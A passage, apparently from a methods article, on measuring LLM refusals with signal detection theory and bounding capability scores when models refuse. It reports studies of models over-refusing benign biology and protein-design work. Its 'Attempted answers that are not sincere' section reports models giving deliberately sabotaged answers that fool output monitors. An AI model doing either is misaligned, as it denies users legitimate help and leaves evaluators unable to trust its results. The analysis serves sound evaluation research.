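| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 32.9% | 3.3 | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.3 | −1.5 |

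Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, yet it barely distinguished dual-use prompts from benign ones.

Weidener and colleagues measure discrimination with Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. J fell from 0.67 for Opus 4.5 to 0.23 for Opus 4.7, and they conclude that the newer version discriminates worse. But J also falls when only the criterion moves. At d' = 2, it drops from 0.68 at c = 0 to 0.48 at c = −1. The d' values for the two versions are also inconclusive, because a hit rate of 100% has no finite z and the usual correction puts it at 99.8%. If the true hit rate had risen from 99.8% to 99.997%, d' would be unchanged, and about 235 trials are too few to detect that difference. Opus 4.7 is clearly less useful for benign protein design, but a lower refusal threshold alone could explain the result.

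### What a system prompt changes

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, by Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth (November 2026), tests whether these instructions change d', c or both. The prompts form eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or offering safe help. Each family has three levels of clarity: a vague instruction, an explicit rule, and an explicit rule with guidance on what to do when in doubt. Each level has three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

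Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models and measured each factor's effect with partial eta squared, the share of variance that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain:

| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The models differed greatly in both d' and c, but changing the prompt mainly affected c. The average c fell from 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering to 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. For a model with a d' of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more, lowering c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d' stayed at about 2.4.

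The results for individual frontier models are much less certain. Ten open-weight models were tested on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. All 13 models shared only eight unsafe requests, so a different response to one of them changes a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The reported d' values of 3.14, 2.88 and 4.08 therefore can't reliably rank the three. The scoring also left out empty replies that a provider had blocked, which may have hidden some refusals. The main result doesn't depend on these models, because prompts also affected c more than d' among the other ten.

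A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the replies without seeing the requests. One person checked 105 replies from the frontier models and agreed with the final labels on 69%. Agreement was high for refusals (18 of 21) but very low for safe help (5 of 27).

### A blank image can move the threshold

An irrelevant input can also change whether a model refuses a request. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky. None of the requests mentioned an image. They tested 17 open models that accept images and text, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all.

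The image clearly moved c in 17 settings, making models stricter in 10 and more permissive in 7. These four models show how the change can differ:

| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | c for refusing | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% to 15.6% | 76.9% to 92.5% | +0.48 to −0.21 | 2.42 to 2.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% to 74.1% | 90.1% to 96.8% | −0.52 to −1.25 | 1.53 to 1.19 |
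| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Clean) | 20.9% to 4.8% | 61.8% to 29.3% | +0.25 to +1.10 | 1.11 to 1.12 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% to 4.2% | 48.2% to 23.8% | +0.92 to +1.21 | 1.76 to 1.01 |

Gemma and LLaVA show almost pure threshold shifts in opposite directions. Pixtral's change was mostly a loss of discrimination, although Zhang and colleagues count it among the seven that became more permissive. Its refusals of harmful requests halved, while its refusals of harmless ones barely changed. Its c still rose because c averages the two rates, so a change in either one moves it. d' clearly changed in 11 of the 22 settings, but c changed more than d' in 16.

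The content of the image mattered little, since an ordinary photograph produced nearly the same shifts as the blank image, with a correlation of 0.97 across settings. In 11 of the 15 settings where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two, neutral text of the same length as the image did not reproduce the shift.

The image also affected refusals when it came after the request. These models process their input from left to right, so a later image can't change how they process the words of the request. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured the average change that the image made to the internal state just before the reply. Adding this change to the internal state for requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100, while adding a random change of the same size did not. This supports the view that the image affects the decision to refuse, at least in that model. The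 researchers don't know why some models become stricter and others more permissive, and they did not test commercial systems with filters around the model.

### Refusals of biology questions

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built a benchmark that measures both kinds of error. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Each model responded to every prompt ten times.

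The share of the first set that models refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the second set, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share. Its rates give a d' of about 2.5 and a c of about −0.5. The harmless questions it refused were mostly close to dangerous topics. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes this pattern to misjudging borderline questions rather than blanket refusal of biology.

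The two sets also differ in ways other than risk. The prompts that models should answer tend to be shorter, less detailed and more conceptual, so a model that refused detailed practical questions regardless of risk would appear to tell risky prompts from safe ones. RefusalBench reduces this problem by keeping the task the same within each group of three.

In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four models, with the same prompts and grading, and found that the refusal rates of three had changed substantially within weeks:

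| Model | Refused in first test | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

In the first test, Gemini's refusals came from the model itself, but in July nearly all came from Google's interface to it. The measured criterion therefore describes a whole system on a particular date, and an evaluator should record the test date and the source of each refusal.

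All four models' answer rates on the harmless set changed by at most about two percentage points. Marshall and colleagues take Gemini's result as evidence that stronger safeguards need not make a model less useful. That practical conclusion is fair, but the result doesn't establish that Gemini got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. If its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 2.2%, a difference of about three refusals per run of 144 prompts, d' would be the same in both tests. Harder harmless prompts, on which models make more mistakes, would give a more precise measurement.

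### Disputed labels

Hits and false alarms depend on someone's judgment of which requests are harmful. If labellers misclassified 5% of the requests in each set, a model that made no mistakes would appear to have a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, giving a d' of only 3.3. Differences between models with very high scores may therefore reflect disagreement with the labels.

For some requests, whether a model should refuse depends on who is asking. Of the 398 prompts that BioTIER says models should refuse, 149 concern dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to discuss. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench also describe legitimate research. For example, designing a protein that binds to a toxin could be a step toward a treatment, yet refusing to help counts as a hit.

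Weidener and colleagues also recalculated J using the explicitly harmful prompts instead of the dual-use ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rose from 0.13 to 0.92, while GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.38 to 0.06. A low score on the dual-use prompts may therefore reflect a different policy on legitimate but sensitive research rather than a failure to detect danger.

The danger in a request may also be hard to see. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, tested AI agents on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 with a concealed hazard. According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. This pattern gives a negative d', so a misplaced threshold probably isn't the cause.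 The systems may have been responding to sensitive-sounding language that was more common in the routine tasks.

### Replies that are neither refusals nor full answers

A model may reply with a clarifying question, a safer alternative or an answer to only part of the request. To calculate d' and c, the evaluator has to count each of these replies as either a refusal or a non-refusal, and studies classify them differently.

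BioTIER counts a reply as a refusal if it gives general information instead of the requested details, but as an answer if it includes some of those details. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer reports its own model's BioTIER results, also counts replies that offer only background or safer alternatives as refusals. Human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) did the same with replies that seemed helpful but withheld the main information. Gupta and Tanwisuth instead count safe help and clarifying questions as non-refusals.

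The choice can look like a difference in threshold. Suppose a model gives these replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Reply | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | 50 | 2 |
| Safer alternative | 34 | 14 |
| Full answer | 16 | 84 |

Counting only outright refusals gives a c of 1, and also counting safer alternatives as refusals gives a c of 0. Both methods give a d' of about 2. An evaluator who keeps the three categories separate can treat them like a confidence scale and get two points on the ROC curve from the same replies.

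Clarifying questions are harder to place on such a scale because they postpone the decision. They made up about a third of all replies in the study by Gupta and Tanwisuth, who count a question in response to a harmful request as a miss, although the model has not provided anything harmful. This may help explain why prompts that encouraged clarification had a slightly lower d' than prompts that encouraged answering (2.28 against 2.46). To find out whether the model eventually helps, the evaluator would have to continue the conversation.

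Partial answers can also be more common than refusals. In RefusalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use prompts, answered 16% fully and gave partial answers to 64%. Many of those partial answers may reflect caution that the refusal rate doesn't measure.

### What sensitivity measured from refusals means

A d' calculated from refusals doesn't measure how much the model knows about biology or computer security. A simple filter could accurately refuse dangerous questions without being able to answer any of them, while an expert model that answers every question would have a d' of zero.

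How often a model refuses is also an imperfect measure of whether it recognises harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth make this point about their own results, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that text models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model may therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. A refusal also does not show whether the model could have done the task, so refusals can lower a capability score even when the model has the ability. This is one reason to test helpful-only models.

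### Whether models can predict their own refusals

If a model's refusals follow a consistent rule that it can report, it should be able to predict them. Gondil (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, plus two paraphrases of each. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence. It then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of its prediction.

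Here the signal is the model's own refusal, not the harmfulness of the request. Predicting a refusal that then happens is a hit, even if the request was harmless and the model should have answered it. The four models, which newer ones have since replaced, gave these results:

| Model | d' | c for predicting refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
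| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

Llama had a higher d' than GPT-5.2 but was less accurate because it predicted refusal too often. Its highest confidence rating was also unreliable, since only 76.3% of the predictions with that rating were correct. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct.

Predictions were much worse for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. GPT-5.2's d' was 1.78 for requests it almost always answered and 0.51 for requests it refused 20–40% of the time. Gondil points out that variable behaviour is inherently harder to predict, so the drop doesn't necessarily show that the model had less insight into its own rule.

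The results also depend on how the evaluator counts partial refusals. For these accuracies, Gondil counted a reply such as "I can't do that, but I can help with this" as a refusal. Counting only full refusals lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy to 56.8%, while Llama's stayed at about 80% because it rarely gave partial refusals.

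## Estimating ability when the model refuses some questions

When a model refuses a question, the evaluator has no answer to score. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 biology questions, refuses 55 and gets 36 of the other 45 right. Its accuracy is 36% if refusals count as wrong and 80% if the evaluator drops them. If the model had answered everything, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 36% to 91%, depending on how many of the 55 it got right.

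Suppose a model answers 45 of 100 questions, gets 36 right, and refuses the other 55. Its score as deployed is 36%, because a user who asked all 100 questions would get 36 correct answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 80%, but it might do better or worse on the ones it refused. If it had answered those too, it could have gotten anywhere from none to all 55 right, so the test shows only that its ability on the whole set is between 36% and 91%.

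Statisticians call this a missing-data problem, and the range follows from a general rule. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, derive it for any outcome between 0 and 1. If v is coverage and a is accuracy on the answered questions, then

lowest possible accuracy = a × v

highest possible accuracy = a × v + (1 − v)

The width of the range is 1 − v, the share of questions that the model refused. Asking 10,000 more questions of the same kind would locate the two ends more precisely, but they would still be 55 points apart. Only a different kind of data, or an assumption about the refused questions, can narrow the range.

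Even a weak assumption can narrow the range. If the evaluator assumes that accuracy on the refused questions is within 20 points of the 80% on the others, the range shrinks to between 69% and 91%. If the evaluator assumes only that the model would do no worse than chance, the lower end of the original range rises to about 50%, because guessing on a test with four options per question would get about 14 of the 55 right. Dominitz and Manski warn that stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible conclusions, and they recommend showing how the result changes as the assumptions get stronger.

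### Why dropping refusals biases the estimate

The 80% would be a fair estimate for the whole test if the refused questions were a random sample of all the questions. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption when it lists safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, as causes of data "missing completely at random". The assumption is reasonable for rate limits, which don't depend on a question's content, but not for refusals, which fall mostly on particular topics.

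The 100 questions might divide like this:

| Topic | Questions | Refused | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratory methods | 40 | 10 | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Dangerous pathogens | 60 | 45 | 9 of 15 (60%) |

Most of the questions the model answered were on its stronger topic, which raised its score to 80%. Weighting its accuracy on each topic by that topic's share of the test gives 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60%, or 72%. This estimate still assumes that, within each topic, the refused questions were no harder than the answered ones.

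Dropping refused questions can also make a model look less able than it is. Some hazards can be recognized only with a good grasp of the material, so a model might refuse the questions it could answer best.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, simulated two classifiers that declined cases near their decision boundaries. If they had answered every case, classifier A would have been 86% accurate and classifier B 74%. On the cases they did answer, the scores were closer, at 86% and 81%. A answered 55% of cases and B 62%, so counting refusals as wrong would give A about 47% and B about 50%, which puts the weaker classifier ahead.

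School examiners have argued for years about the same choice, whether to mark unanswered questions wrong or ignore them. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, marked them all wrong until 2012. Since 2015, according to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, it has ignored questions that a student did not reach but still marked skipped questions wrong. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) found that the choice of method can substantially change a country's average mathematics score. Its simulations also show that marking unanswered questions wrong biases results if students skip for reasons unrelated to whether they know the answer, while ignoring them biases results if students skip only questions they would get wrong.

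Robitzsch still defends marking skipped questions as wrong, partly because a country could otherwise raise its average by telling students to skip hard ones. A developer could likewise raise a model's score on an ordinary benchmark that drops refusals by training the model to refuse hard questions. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is reassuring, so the developer has an incentive to lower it, and counting refusals as wrong lets a model appear safe because it refused.

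### How SecureBio ranked a model that refused half the test

SecureBio faced this problem when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory methods, and refused no questions. SecureBio described this as the highest score of any leading model that answered more than 50% of the test. It said only Claude Opus 4 scored higher, but Opus 4 refused over half the questions and its score covers only the ones it answered. SecureBio's charts show models that refused more than 25% of a test as faint points.

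This presentation makes the problem clear, but it cannot show which model knows more molecular biology. If Opus 4 had refused 55% of the questions and scored 60% on the rest, its accuracy on the whole test could be anywhere from 27% to 82%. It would beat GPT-5.5 only if it could correctly answer more than 53% of the questions it refused. On a second test, about dangerous human pathogens, Opus 4 again outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test.

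In a third test, World Class Bio, the scoring rule changes the order. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. Three earlier OpenAI models did better on the questions they answered, but each refused about 16% of the test:

| Model | Refusals dropped | Refusals counted as wrong (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 63.2% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.2% | 51–53% |

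GPT-5.5's last figure is a range because the model itself refused 4.9% of the questions, and it is unclear whether the published score already excludes them. GPT-5.5 ranks fourth under the first rule and is about level with GPT-5.2 Pro under the second.

SecureBio also found refusals that contained answers on ABLE, a series of protein-design tasks in which the model works as an agent with software tools. GPT-5.5 would often say it couldn't help and then propose a safer alternative that met many of the original requirements. On one task, every run contained a refusal statement, yet the average score was above zero. SecureBio's corrected scores leave out every run with a refusal statement, even if the model went on to complete the task, which discards evidence of ability. To estimate competence, it is better to score whatever the model produced and treat only the rest as missing. OpenAI notes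 in its report on GPT-5.5 that the high refusal rate limited the analysis of ABLE.

### Refusals in tests of persuasion

Whether the scoring rule matters in practice depends on how unevenly models refuse. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published persuasion tests and gave them all to the same 15 models. Some tests ask for honest argument, such as making the case for a view on a social issue, while others ask for manipulation, such as playing a con artist who talks someone into donating money. Five of the seven academic studies behind these tests don't mention refusals.

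The researchers ranked the models on each test and measured how well the rankings agreed, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average agreement was 0.252 when a refusal scored zero and 0.342 when they excluded refusals and empty replies. The 95% interval for the increase is 0.06 to 0.14, so the scoring rule changes the rankings. But agreement was low under both rules, so refusals of this kind explain only part of the disagreement.

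A few models account for most of the change. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a codeword. Excluding its refusals leaves it with no score on that game, so it drops out of the ranking, and this alone accounts for 0.054 of the 0.090 increase. The rankings therefore agree better partly because they no longer include a model whose ability the game couldn't measure.

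Indirect refusals had a larger effect. In one test, the models had to write paragraphs supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it. The rate at which models declined the task, openly or not, ranged from 12% to 84%, and the models that declined most often tended to score lowest (a correlation of −0.81).

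When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, the models' ranking changed greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91% of these paragraphs, compared with a median of 63% across models, and the test's average agreement with the others rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The original score had mostly measured willingness. The new score, like any that drops refusals, can be skewed by which claims a model chooses to support, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have supported the ones that were easiest to defend. If it supported the claim in about 36% of paragraphs and succeeded with 91% of those, its success rate when fully willing could be anywhere from about 33% to 97%.

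### Separating filters from the model

A provider's filter can block a request before the model starts work on it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) recorded these blocks separately from the model's own refusals. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, three times each on the routine and concealed-hazard biology tasks described earlier. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. In most combinations, the filter caused more refusals than the model did.

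For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of attempts at the routine tasks. The model itself refused another 4% of all attempts, or about 7% of those that got past the filter. When the researchers asked it to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing the task, the filter again blocked 40%, but the model refused 20% of all attempts, or a third of those it received.

Evaluators need to log filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals, because a blocked request doesn't show what the model could do or would have been willing to do. They can recover the missing answers if the provider switches off the filter, as OpenAI did for SecureBio, but the model will still refuse where it learned to in training. Wintermute and colleagues found that combinations that refused routine tasks more often also refused hazardous ones more often (a correlation of 0.91), which they attribute to filters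 reacting to words such as "pathogen". By contrast, a model that refuses after inspecting the data may be responding to the problem itself, so its refusals are more likely to be related to its ability.

Providers usually indicate when they have blocked a reply. OpenAI and xAI return a fixed message, and Anthropic records "refusal" as the reason the reply stopped. Technical failures also need their own category in the logs, since only 4,627 of the 5,136 runs in this study produced a scorable verdict. An evaluator who sees only a blank reply could mistake a block or a technical failure for inability.

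If the logs don't show where a refusal came from, changing the system prompt can provide weaker evidence. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. They interpret the stability as a sign that Anthropic's refusals depend more on its interface than on the model. But a model that had learned to refuse very consistently would also have stable refusal rates.

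### Ways to narrow the range

**Matched harmless questions.** For each sensitive question, an evaluator can write a harmless one that requires the same skill. RefusalBench matches its prompts this way, but it scores only refusals, so measuring ability would require questions with checkable answers.

If a model refuses the sensitive version of a question but solves the harmless version, it probably has the general skill, though it may lack specific knowledge about the sensitive topic. Evaluators can partly check for this gap using the pairs in which the model answers both versions. If it scores 80% on the harmless versions in those pairs and 70% on the sensitive ones, the evaluator should lower the estimate for the refused questions accordingly.

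**Repeated runs.** A model that refuses a question once may answer it when asked again. Suppose the model in the opening example is asked each of its 55 refused questions ten more times, answers 30 of them at least once, and averages 50% accuracy on those 30. They add 15 expected correct answers, and the other 25 questions remain unknown, so the range shrinks from 36–91% to 51–76%.

The evaluator should average the answered runs for each question before averaging across questions. Suppose a model answers one question in all ten runs and gets it right nine times. It answers another in only two of the ten runs and gets it right once. Pooling the 12 answers gives 83%, because the first question counts five times as much as the second. Averaging the two questions' scores of 90% and 50% gives 70%.

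Choe and colleagues prove that this kind of correction can recover the score a model would get if it answered every question, provided that every question has some chance of being answered and that, on any given question, whether the model refuses is unrelated to whether its answer would be correct. They also describe a more efficient method that combines a prediction of the score on each question with a prediction of how likely the model is to answer it. But if a model always refuses a question, its answers to other questions don't rule out even the lowest score on that one. Ten runs may be too few to tell whether a model always refuses a question, since a question it answers 5% of the time has only a 40% chance of being answered at least once.

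The second condition is also less safe to assume for language models than for the classifiers in the proof, which make one fixed prediction for each input. A model that reasons before replying may reason differently each time, and that reasoning may determine both whether it refuses and whether its answer is right. If it answers only in the runs where it has misunderstood the question, its accuracy on those answers will understate its ability.

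Some developers give evaluators a less restricted, "helpful-only" version of a model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task on DNA synthesis screening that the version intended for release refused, so its score could have been anything from the lowest possible to the highest. The helpful-only version set a new record on the task. Counting the refusal as a failure would have missed the strongest result of the assessment.

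The helpful-only version and the version that refuses may differ in ability as well as willingness, because the training that changes refusals can change other behaviour. An evaluator can check this by comparing their scores on questions that both answer. If the scores match, the helpful-only version's answers are a reasonable substitute for the answers the other version refused to give.

When none of these options is available, an evaluator can at least test whether the conclusions depend on how refusals are handled. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in which models choose between two options, excludes refusals from its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question. This tests only one way of filling in the refusals, so calculating the lowest and highest possible scores is more thorough because every other way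 gives a score between them.

### Attempted answers that are not sincere

All these calculations assume that a model is trying when it answers, which is not always true. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains deliberate errors that make it useless, even when they could refuse openly. The behaviour varies unpredictably between models in the same family, and more capable models are better at it.

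The effect of disguised refusals on a score depends on how the evaluator grades replies. If the grader judges only whether a reply looks harmful, disguised refusals count as successes, and the model appears more dangerous than its replies are. Panfilov and colleagues report that such replies fooled every output-based monitor they tested. If the grader uses an answer key, the same replies count as ordinary mistakes, and the model appears less able than it is.

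When there is an answer key, disguised refusals can also raise the upper end of the range. In the opening example, the model got nine of its 45 answers wrong. If those errors could be deliberate, its accuracy when fully willing could be as high as 100%, not 91%. The lower end is still 36%, because the model gave 36 correct answers.

Probes reliably detected the dishonest replies, and the researchers checked the probes on datasets with verifiable outcomes. An evaluator without access to internal states can check whether the model answers sensitive questions much less accurately than the harmless questions paired with them. Such a gap could also mean that the model knows less about the sensitive topic, but that is unlikely if a helpful-only version answers both kinds equally well.

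## Estimating and reporting both quantities from raw counts

An evaluator gives two language models the same 200 factual claims, 100 true and 100 false, and asks whether each one is true. Model A answers "true" to 60 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones, while Model B answers "true" to 90 and 38. Each model judges 152 claims correctly, so both score 76%, but they make different mistakes:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c for answering "true" |
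|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 8% | 76% | 1.66 | +0.58 |
| Model B | 90% | 38% | 76% | 1.59 | −0.49 |

Model A rejects too many true claims and Model B accepts too many false ones, so A needs a lower threshold for answering "true" and B needs a higher one. An instruction to be more sceptical would probably help B and hurt A. Moving both thresholds to c = 0 would raise accuracy only to about 80% for A and 79% for B, so most of their errors come from limited sensitivity. Both models need more knowledge or better evidence, for example from a search tool, to remove those errors.

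### Standard errors and sample size

With 100 claims of each kind, chance alone could have produced somewhat different counts. The usual approximation for the standard error of d' is

SE(d') = √( H(1 − H) / [N₁ φ(z(H))²] + FA(1 − FA) / [N₀ φ(z(FA))²] )

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of true and false claims and φ is the height of the bell curve. For Model A this is √(0.016 + 0.033), or 0.22. The false-alarm rate contributes more because it is close to zero, where a small change in a rate moves z a long way. One more false alarm would lower A's d' by 0.06, while one more hit would raise it by only 0.03.

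The standard error for Model B is 0.21. The two sensitivities differ by 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.53 to +0.68, so the audit can't show which model is more sensitive. It does show that their thresholds differ. The standard error of c is half that of d', and the two criteria differ by 1.06, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.37.

*The sampling distribution of d'* (Miller, 1996) checked the approximation against exact calculations and found that it gives quite accurate intervals with at least 50 to 100 trials per condition, although it can understate the variance by about 10%.

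For models with rates like these, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level requires roughly this many claims:

| True difference in d' | Claims of each kind |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 830 |
| 0.1 | 7,400 |

These numbers assume that the two models' errors are unrelated. Models usually get many of the same questions wrong, and a paired test, which compares them question by question, removes that shared variation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 accuracy comparisons on a public leaderboard and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the standard formula for unpaired scores would require.

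Eleven of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the size shown. On one benchmark of 10,042 questions, two models' scores differed by 0.46 percentage points, and reliably detecting a gap that small would take about twice as many questions.

### Related questions

The standard error formula also assumes that each claim is an independent trial. If several claims come from the same article, a model that misunderstands the article may get all of them wrong. With m claims per article and a correlation of ρ between answers about the same article, the variance grows by a factor of

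1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose each article in the audit supplies five claims, all true or all false, and ρ is 0.3. The variance is then 2.2 times as large, and the standard error of A's d' rises from 0.22 to 0.33.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were the same width in both cases, and with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

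The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The evaluator randomly draws whole articles, with replacement, until the sample has as many articles as the original. The evaluator then recalculates d' and c using all the claims from each drawn article. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each measure gives its interval. To compare two models, the evaluator uses the same resampled articles for both and records the difference each time. Laubrock treated each human text and all the AI texts derived from it as one group for the same reason.

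Resampling whole articles matters even more if each article supplies both true and false claims. An article whose subject makes everything sound plausible raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. These increases partly cancel in d', which is a difference, but add up in c.

A cluster bootstrap needs enough groups to resample, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as a conventional minimum. In Qiu's tests, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates. On a benchmark of programming tasks, they contained it 53% of the time when the tasks came from two code repositories, and never when they came from one. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly worked much better.

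### Rates of 0% and 100%

If Model A had accepted none of the false claims, z(FA) would be minus infinity and d' could not be calculated. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding half a response to each count:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (signal trials + 1)

FA = (false alarms + 0.5) / (noise trials + 1)

An older rule changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) or 1 − 1/(2N). *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two rules in simulations. The log-linear correction was usually less biased and always underestimated d', whereas the older rule could err in either direction. The bias was worst with extreme criteria. For an observer with a true d' of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the older rule gave an average estimate of 0.56 from 100 trials.

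Evaluators should apply the log-linear correction to every model in a comparison, including those without extreme rates. In the audit, the correction lowers d' only slightly, from 1.66 to 1.63 for A and from 1.59 to 1.56 for B.

A correction cannot establish how sensitive a model is if the model makes no mistakes. Its corrected d' would be 4.0 with 20 trials of each kind, 5.2 with 100 and 6.6 with 1,000. These values reflect the number of trials, since a perfect score sets no upper limit on sensitivity. Harder questions can solve this problem. Miller found that 50 to 100 trials of each kind are probably enough when d' is below 3, but that values near 5 can require up to 1,000.

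Unequal numbers of trials can also create false differences in sensitivity. Miller simulated experiments in which two groups of people had the same sensitivity, but one group completed 20 trials of each kind and the other 80. The group with fewer trials appeared significantly more sensitive in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'* (2024) found that the distortion from corrections depends on the number of trials and the difficulty of the task.

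The bootstrap is also unreliable at extreme rates. If the model gave no false alarms, every resample also contains none, so the interval has zero width, as if the rate were known exactly. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tests a version of the bootstrap that adds one artificial group containing one success and one failure.

### What pooling does to d'

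Combining counts from different sources before calculating d' can give a result that describes none of them. Together, Models A and B accept 75% of the true claims and 23% of the false ones. Those rates give a d' of 1.41, which is lower than either model's own value. They also give a c of 0.03, which makes two biased models look like one unbiased model. Averaging the models' separate d' values gives 1.62.

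Mixing easy and hard questions has a similar effect. Suppose an unbiased model has a d' of 4 on half the questions and 1 on the other half. Its pooled hit and false-alarm rates are 83% and 17%, which give a d' of 1.94, below the average of 2.5.

Pooling can also make a model appear sensitive when it isn't. A model that can't tell true claims from false ones might still answer "true" to 80% of claims about geography and 20% of claims about medicine. If 90 of the 100 geography claims are true and 90 of the 100 medical claims are false, its pooled hit rate is 74% and its pooled false-alarm rate is 26%. That gives a d' of 1.29, even though d' is zero within each topic.

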